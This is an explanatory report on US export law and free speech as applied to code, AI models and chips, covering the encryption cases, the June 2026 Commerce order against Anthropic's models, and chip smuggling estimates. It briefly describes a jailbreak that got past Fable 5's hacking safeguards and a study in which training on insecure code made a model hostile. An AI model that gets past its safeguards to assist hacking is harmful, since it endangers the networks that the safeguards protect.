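In the 1990s three people sued the US government over its encryption rules. They argued that a program is speech protected by the First Amendment, so officials could not require its author to get a licence before publishing it. The government changed its rules before any higher court gave a final answer, although people often say that the courts agreed and struck down the export controls. Similarly, in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to two AI models, then withdrew the order before a judge had ruled on it.

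### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

A federal lawsuit begins in a district court, whose ruling binds only the parties. The loser can take the case to an appeals court, whose published opinions bind the district courts in its region, and then ask the Supreme Court to hear it. None of the encryption cases reached the Supreme Court.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department had no objection to the book but decided that a disk containing the same code was a munition. Karn sued, arguing that the distinction was irrational and violated his freedom of speech. A district judge in Washington ruled against him in March 1996, holding that courts could not review what the department put on the munitions list. The judge was willing to assume that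 the First Amendment covered the code, but found that the government was regulating the disk because of what it could do abroad, regardless of the ideas it expressed. After control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules. The case ended without a further ruling on the Constitution.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written a cipher called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining it. He won in the district court, which held in 1996 that the licensing rules were a prior restraint and in 1997 that the Commerce Department's version was one too. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed, two to one. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a later appeals ruling that reviews the encryption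 cases, explains that the majority relied on how cryptographers use source code, which is to state an idea precisely and let colleagues test it. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs and people can hardly read. The dissenting judge thought that source code was a tool for building an encryption machine, even if professors also used it to show one another what they had built.

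The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The White House had announced two weeks earlier that it would relax the rules, and once it did so in January 2000, there was nothing left to rehear. Bernstein then challenged the remaining rules, but a judge dismissed the case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

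Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, finding that such code was mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It also held that the government could regulate what the code does if the rule passed intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to substantially serve an important public interest. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the old or the new export rules would pass that test.

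| Case | What the plaintiff wanted to export or post | District court | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | A disk of source code from a published book | Government won, 1996 | Sent back after the rules changed, 1997 |
| Bernstein | Source code and a paper on his own cipher | Bernstein won, 1996 and 1997 | Bernstein won in May 1999, but the court withdrew its opinion in September |
| Junger | Encryption programs for a course website | Government won, 1998 | Code is protected speech, but no ruling on the export rules, 2000 |

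The claim that courts struck down the controls therefore rests on one district judge, whose rulings concerned one plaintiff. Other exporters still needed licences until the government changed its rules. The lawsuits probably contributed to that change, since officials faced a rehearing they could lose, as well as a hostile bill in Congress. But because the government changed the rules before a final ruling, it could still use the same legal arguments in later cases.

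### The Third Circuit on functional code

The latest appeals ruling on code came from a dispute about guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department ordered the company to take them down, arguing, as officials had about encryption, that posting technical data online exports it to foreigners. Von Sohsten recounts in *Is Code Protected Speech?* that an appeals court refused in 2016 to let the company repost the files while its lawsuit continued, because nobody could recall them if the company later lost. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018, and a State Department spokesman said the Justice Department had advised that the government would probably have lost the case.

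New Jersey then made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions for programming a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed sued, arguing that all computer code is protected speech. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously rejected that argument. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

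In her opinion for the court, Judge Cheryl Krause disputes the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to music. She reasons that playing or writing music is always expressive, while code can perform a task without anyone expressing anything. She adds that code does not count as speech just because it could teach somebody something, since robbing a bank can also teach people how to rob banks. If all code were protected speech, laws against spreading ransomware would be in doubt. Krause tells judges to look at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

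The court did not apply this test to the gun files. Defense Distributed's complaint listed many types of file, including some that the New Jersey statute does not cover, such as plain text about firearms laws. It did not explain which files could program a printer or what the files expressed. The district judge offered the company a chance to add those facts, but it declined. The court therefore decided that some code falls outside the First Amendment without deciding which code does.

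On 10 August 2026, the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case, No. 26-184. According to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The court requested a response on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice wanted a closer look. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and by early December the court had not decided whether to hear the case. If it refuses, the Third Circuit's test will stand in that region, but courts elsewhere will be free to reject it.

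### Weights, algorithms and research papers

The rulings on code don't settle how the First Amendment applies to AI models. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect training algorithms but not model weights. People write algorithms in languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them to students, much as cryptographers did with Snuffle. Weights are trillions of numbers that no one reads or debates one by one, and they determine what a machine computes. Mark and Scher wrote the paper to help lawmakers draft restrictions that survive in court. Scher works at MIRI, which favours strict limits on AI.

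There are also good arguments that the First Amendment covers model weights. In a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, presumed that the amendment covered both source and object code when one programmer sent it to another. Weights are therefore not excluded just because most people can't read them. A laboratory that publishes weights with a paper also lets other researchers test the paper's claims, which is close to the use that persuaded the Ninth Circuit in Bernstein's case. The answer under the Third Circuit's test might then depend on who receives the weights. The same file could count as speech when a university shares it for study and as a product when a company installs it on a customer's server, but a public download serves both groups at once.

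Another argument is that models produce language. Mark and Scher think courts will treat text that a person creates with a model as that person's own speech and protect it. They also note that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, so speech can be protected even when the speaker has no rights of his own. This does not make the file of weights speech, but taking away a tool can still burden the people who speak with it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, even though those materials are not speech.

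Even if the First Amendment covers weights, the government may still be able to restrict them. The Second Circuit upheld the ban on the DVD software because the law targeted what the code did, which was to unlock the discs. The government could make the same argument about a model that breaks into computer networks. The argument would be harder to make about a model that is dangerous because of what it explains to a reader, such as how to grow a virus, because the harm then comes from what the words communicate.

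Research papers have the strongest protection. To stop a newspaper from printing secrets, the government must usually prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher conclude that a law making AI research secret would need hard evidence of danger, which the government had for the bomb. The evidence on AI and cyberattacks has grown since they wrote, but a paper on more efficient training is several steps away from any attack. The research limits in MIRI's own draft treaty would face this test if Congress enacted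 them.

### When a licence is a prior restraint

Under a licensing scheme, unlike a ban, an applicant may get permission. Courts still treat the licensing of speech as a prior restraint, because an official who can refuse or delay a licence may silence people without giving a reason. Mark and Scher use earlier cases about film censors and parade permits to identify four safeguards that such a scheme needs: clear standards, a prompt decision, review by a court, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. The munitions licences for encryption lacked almost all of these, which was Bernstein's main complaint.

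The safeguards matter less if a rule applies regardless of what the speech is about. A licence requirement for any training run above 10^26 operations probably qualifies as such a rule, because it depends on the amount of computing and not on what the model may discuss. A rule that a model must refuse questions about biological weapons looks more like a rule about content. If courts treated it as one, it would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning that it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Governments rarely pass that test, but they can when national security is at stake. In 2010, for example, the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups about international law and peaceful negotiation.

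Critics of licensing object that safety tests will end up shaping what models say on other subjects. Training can have unintended side effects. For example, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it hostile in conversations unrelated to code. Mark and Scher acknowledge the problem but expect a better understanding of models to reduce it. They also think Congress would have to create a licensing system by statute, because under the major questions doctrine courts do not let agencies claim powers of great economic importance without clear authorisation. Licences for chips avoid most of the speech problem, since chips are not a form of expression, although a developer could argue that a limit on chips was a disguised limit on publishing.

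### State right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators want to protect computing without waiting for judges to decide whether it is speech. Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. It lets state and local authorities restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It defines these resources to include both cryptography and machine learning. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted a model version for other states.

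Montana's standard resembles strict scrutiny but also protects property, so a data centre owner would not have to prove that his chips express anything. The standard could defeat a county rule that capped the size of computer clusters without good evidence of harm.

The protection is weaker than it sounds because it covers only lawful purposes, so a legislature can get around it by making a purpose unlawful. A legislature can also override the act with a later statute. Federal law overrides state law, so a state right-to-compute act cannot block federal chip controls or a federal licensing system, and it could not have helped Montanans who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

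### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) explains that the order called for a voluntary system in which the government would test leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licences. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking and passed them to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer networks.

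At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The restriction applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees and to foreigners living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

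Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, so Americans also lost access under an order about foreigners. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he wrote again to let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew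 the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

### What each side says happened

Both sides agree that the dispute began with Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the treasury secretary. The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

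Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the government's account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. He claimed that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. Another official accused the company of "recklessness".

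A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that the company had refused to fix anything. The two accounts are partly compatible. If Anthropic would not withdraw the model until it had seen the evidence, officials who thought they had proof may have taken that as a refusal.

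Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon, and officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

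Anthropic said on 30 June that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, which the first statement had not mentioned. But all eight other models that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including one of its own smaller models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, foreigners could get what the order denied them from a Chinese supplier, at least for the reported flaws. The encryption rules also restricted what foreigners could get elsewhere.

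Outsiders can't check either account fully, because Anthropic was judging its own product and the government published no evidence. Amazon has mixed interests, since it competes with Anthropic but also invests in it and supplies it with computing power. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and asking the government to lift the restrictions, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. Their support is some evidence for Anthropic's account, though most of them had probably not seen Amazon's report.

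### The terms for lifting the order

Most public information about the settlement comes from Anthropic's announcement. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine programming, and those requests then go to the older model.

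Anthropic also made several promises about future models:

- Government evaluators will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before general release.
- The company will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
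- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed score depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. A technique that only reproduced what older models could do would score low. If the two sides had agreed on such a scale before 12 June, they could have discussed how a jailbreak scored instead of only each other's attitude.

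Neither side has explained which of these steps persuaded the government. Most of them extend the voluntary testing in the 2 June executive order, but a company that has just lost its best product for 18 days may not feel free to decline. OpenAI received no such letter. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that in the same month, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, at the government's request. In practice, both companies had to get permission before a general release, although the executive order disclaimed any licensing.

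### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's letter used a procedure that lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the letter poorly because the letter's restrictions also covered Canadians and Britons.

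The harder problem is that these laws apply to exports. When someone in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, the weights stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and only an answer crosses the border. When a foreigner inside the United States uses the model, even the answer stays in the country. The government can restrict that person's access only through the deemed export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national.

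The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) casts doubt on whether users receive any such release, because they never see the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department also concluded that using software remotely is not an export, and companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

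One of the government's best replies is that a rival can use distillation to obtain some of the technology itself from the model's answers. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with the model a release.

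Rozenshtein suggests another reply, based on export law's definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop or use controlled items. Some of those items are tools for cyberattacks, so a model's answer explaining how to build one might be controlled technology, and the user clearly receives the answer. This theory could justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers. But to justify cutting off every foreign user, including those who want help with homework, the government would have to show that the safeguards could not block dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

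Weights are the easiest part of the model to fit into export law. A foreign employee who can open the weights file probably receives a release of technology. But a licence rule limited to weights would barely have affected customers, and it might have kept some of the researchers who could repair the safeguards away from the model. The Trump administration had rescinded the one published control on weights the year before, so the department had no existing rule on weights to apply.

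### The lawsuit of 23 June

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, used Fable 5 and employed programmers in Canada. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reports that Legion argued no existing export category covers access to a model in the cloud. The company said in its complaint that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest".

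Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court had used in February to strike down the president's emergency tariffs. According to Rasser, Legion relied too on a law that exempts "informational materials" from controls under the president's emergency economic powers. That law protects the free exchange of ideas, but the department issued its order under a different statute that has no such exemption. Legion's argument from the exemption would matter more if the government tried to defend the order under its emergency powers.

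No judge ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after access returned. Legion had got what it needed, as Bernstein largely had in 2000. But the January 2000 reform was a published rule that every exporter could rely on, while the June 2026 withdrawal concerned two models from one company. The department did not give up its claim that access to a hosted model can require a licence.

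### Control within hours, without published standards

Nobody could have switched off PGP, but the June order took effect within hours because Fable 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. This is strong evidence that a government can enforce a restriction on a hosted model if the company obeys, but it doesn't apply to published weights, which no one can recall.

The order also affected far more people than it targeted, because Anthropic knew too little about its users to sort them by nationality. Another provider could prepare for such an order by collecting proof of nationality from everyone who opens an account. That would allow a narrower shutdown, but it would extend the identity checks proposed in 2024 from people who rent computing power to the far larger number who use chatbots.

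The procedure had few of the safeguards that courts require when a licence affects speech. Anthropic got no hearing, and the letter set no standard for the company to meet and no date for review. The public learned the wording only because someone gave it to Bloomberg, which published it four days later. A former State Department lawyer argues in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that private letters of this kind are routine, but that one covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Such letters normally concern sales to particular buyers, and public rules often follow.

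Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with a dozen questions, most of which an encryption exporter could have asked in 1990. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and who could restore access and by what criteria. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology.

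The government has reason to keep the details of an unrepaired jailbreak secret, because publishing them would teach attackers how to use it, but it can still publish the legal standard, the deadline and the route of appeal. An agency that had to consult for months could not deal with an urgent threat. Rasser proposes a permanent agency that could review an urgent claim in 72 hours and order a temporary remedy, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. The remedies would range from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to a shutdown for an acute threat, and companies could go to court.

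On the day it received the letter, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". As the law stands, the department could send another company the same kind of letter, and that company would have to comply before contesting it.

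## Trade and smuggling records on AI chips since 2022

The two models in the June 2026 order never left their servers, but an AI chip may pass through several companies and countries before anyone switches it on. These transfers are documented in invoices, import statistics and sometimes court files. Researchers have used these records to estimate how many restricted chips have reached China since the United States began limiting exports in October 2022.

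### Chip limits from October 2022 to January 2026

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains that the first rules restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A chip needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same processing power, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained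 a leading model on H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-speed threshold and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower than the H100 but good at running trained models. The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

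President Biden's last chip rule, in January 2025, would have extended licensing to most of the world. That May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the rule in the regulations until November 2026.

The next change favoured exporters. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would now review applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Exporters could sell China at most half as many of a given chip as they shipped to American customers. An independent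 American laboratory had to test samples, and buyers had to screen remote users. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

The Washington think tank IFP estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Few arrived at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was now limiting imports itself, to reduce its dependence on American technology. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

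*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia then stopped shipping and did not explain why. According to the same report, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips works out to $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sales, or one of the figures does not cover what it appears to.

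### Renting abroad and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not import chips could still use them abroad. *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for a data centre where the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Chinese developers later connected to such centres remotely. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the power used by data centre equipment grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 900 in 2025.

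Renting computing power remotely was generally lawful, because the Commerce Department's advisory opinions on remote access covered rented computing power as well as software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows this exemption. It still does not treat a customer's remote connection as an export, but it requires a licence to ship or transfer the chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries.

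Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. If each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in earlier examples, the chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. But they could run about 20 copies of Kimi K3. The limit is therefore much stricter for companies that want to train a leading model than for those that want to use one.

The rule counts linked data centres together, which closes a gap like the one that let buyers in the 1990s build clusters from exempt computers. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer qualifies as an American company.

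Within days, Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nvidia had already been tightening its own terms, requiring partners to reserve at least 51 percent of their capacity for customers outside China, as Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. But the export rule does not cover chips installed in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may still build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

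### Estimates of smuggled chips

Most estimates of smuggling start from known cases and adjust for undetected ones. Researchers often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the computing power of an H100 counts as half an H100.

| Source | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 | A probability model based on known cases |
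| Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Indictments and press investigations, with an allowance for undetected smuggling |
| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* | 2024–25 | More than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia | Chinese import records compared with Malaysian export records |
| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | At least about $11 billion | Trade statistics and the average price of a server |

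Epoch AI traced nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled compute to indictments and investigative reporting. The low end of its estimated range would therefore be right only if there was almost no other smuggling. If the median is right, researchers and prosecutors have already found about 45 percent of the total, which is a high detection rate for smuggling. That rate may be correct, because large shipments of servers are hard to hide, or the estimate may depend too heavily on known cases.

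Trade statistics provide a separate check because they do not depend on anyone being caught. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes. Customs officers in the exporting country usually record where a shipment is going next, but Chinese officers record where the goods were made. If a server made in Taiwan goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia and China lists it as an import from Taiwan. This helps explain why China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China.

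The server category also includes ordinary machines that need no licence. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the servers must contain AI chips, because the average price of those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia was between $350,000 and $450,000. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. The price is good evidence that expensive AI hardware was moving, but it doesn't show which chip model was inside or whether a particular sale was licensed. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, which sells supply-chain data, also estimates from its own records that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Outsiders can't fully check those records. At 1.25 kilowatts for each H100, that would be about 1.2 million chips.

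Court cases give firmer evidence about individual schemes. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. That December the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors brought a case over servers worth about $2.5 billion. At $400,000 each, those would be about 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips, roughly a third of what CNAS considered the most likely total for 2024.

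Indictments are unproven accusations and cover only the schemes that someone noticed, so a rise in cases may reflect more smuggling or better enforcement. CSET calls it indisputable that chips are reaching China but says the exact volume is unknown. That is a fair reading of the evidence, since every method shows a substantial trade but none can measure it within a factor of two.

### China's total computing power

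Smuggled chips are one of several sources of China's computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful purchases and domestic production. Huxiu cites an estimate that Chinese companies could use another million or so remotely, three-quarters of them in South-East Asia. An unsigned estimate in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the world's rentable supply at about 9 million H100-equivalents, so Chinese companies would be using about a ninth of it.

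| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Lawful purchases and domestic chips, through 2025 | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chips rented abroad, before the November 2026 rule | About 1 million |

The three add up to about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. The close match is encouraging, but it may partly reflect shared data, and the figures do not all refer to the same date. Leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China had access to roughly a seventh of the total.

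US policy on legal sales could change these figures more than smuggling does. IFP thought the January rule might permit the sale of a million H200s. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so those sales would have exceeded Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025. The Chinese government, rather than the US government, kept most of those chips out of China.

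China's own production is growing but still small by comparison. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. Even if each had matched an H100, which none did, they would have equalled 2 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI also noted that the supply was split among many developers and that the chips often had defects. Production also depends on advanced memory, which is scarce in China and which the United States restricts as well.

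### Delays, workarounds and gains in efficiency

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's main problem. In November 2026, people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expected the time between major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries their account, also reports that Z.AI, the maker of the GLM models, had missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and might not release it until 2027.

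These are forecasts from unnamed people, and a company may exaggerate its difficulties to win help from its government. One source also attributed Z.AI's delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, and a single missed date can't show how much each cause contributed. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, partly to offset the shortage of chips.

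Chip shortages have affected services as well as training. Huxiu reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's release because it lacked computing power. Doubao, a chatbot with more than 200 million daily users, needed so many chips to answer questions that fewer were left for training. Booming demand would have strained supply even without export controls, and American companies have also run short of chips. China's own import limits made the shortage worse.

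K3 is evidence of leakage. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign cloud services to train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In November Bloomberg reported on documents showing a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If the government is right, Moonshot evaded the controls to build the strongest Chinese open model, so the model is not evidence of what a company could do while complying with them.

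Efficiency gains make the effect of chip controls harder to see, because a control could delay a developer that still improves quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a developer that loses half its chips can reach the same ability about 3.6 months later. If it falls threefold, the delay is 7.6 months. Z.AI says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size. Such savings reduce the harm from a chip shortage, but a company with more chips could use the same savings to go further.

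The same arithmetic gives a rough benchmark for the lag between the two countries. A developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would trail by about 10 months at the tenfold rate, or 21 months at the threefold rate. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a shorter lag on cyber attacks, of four to seven months. Efficiency may be improving faster than either rate, or distillation may have closed part of the gap. National compute totals are also a poor guide to how much one company can gather for a single training run. The short lag does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how long it would have been without them.

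### Slowing rivals or speeding up their independence

Supporters argue that even leaky controls raise a rival's costs and limit how many large experiments it can run. Prices offer some support for this. Downing reports that black-market prices for racks of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million by early November, before the rental rule, which suggests that buyers could not get enough through other channels. Outside China, the cost of renting a B300 fell 7 percent in November, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A better test would compare the price of the same chip inside and outside China over several years. Equal prices would mean the controls were having little effect.

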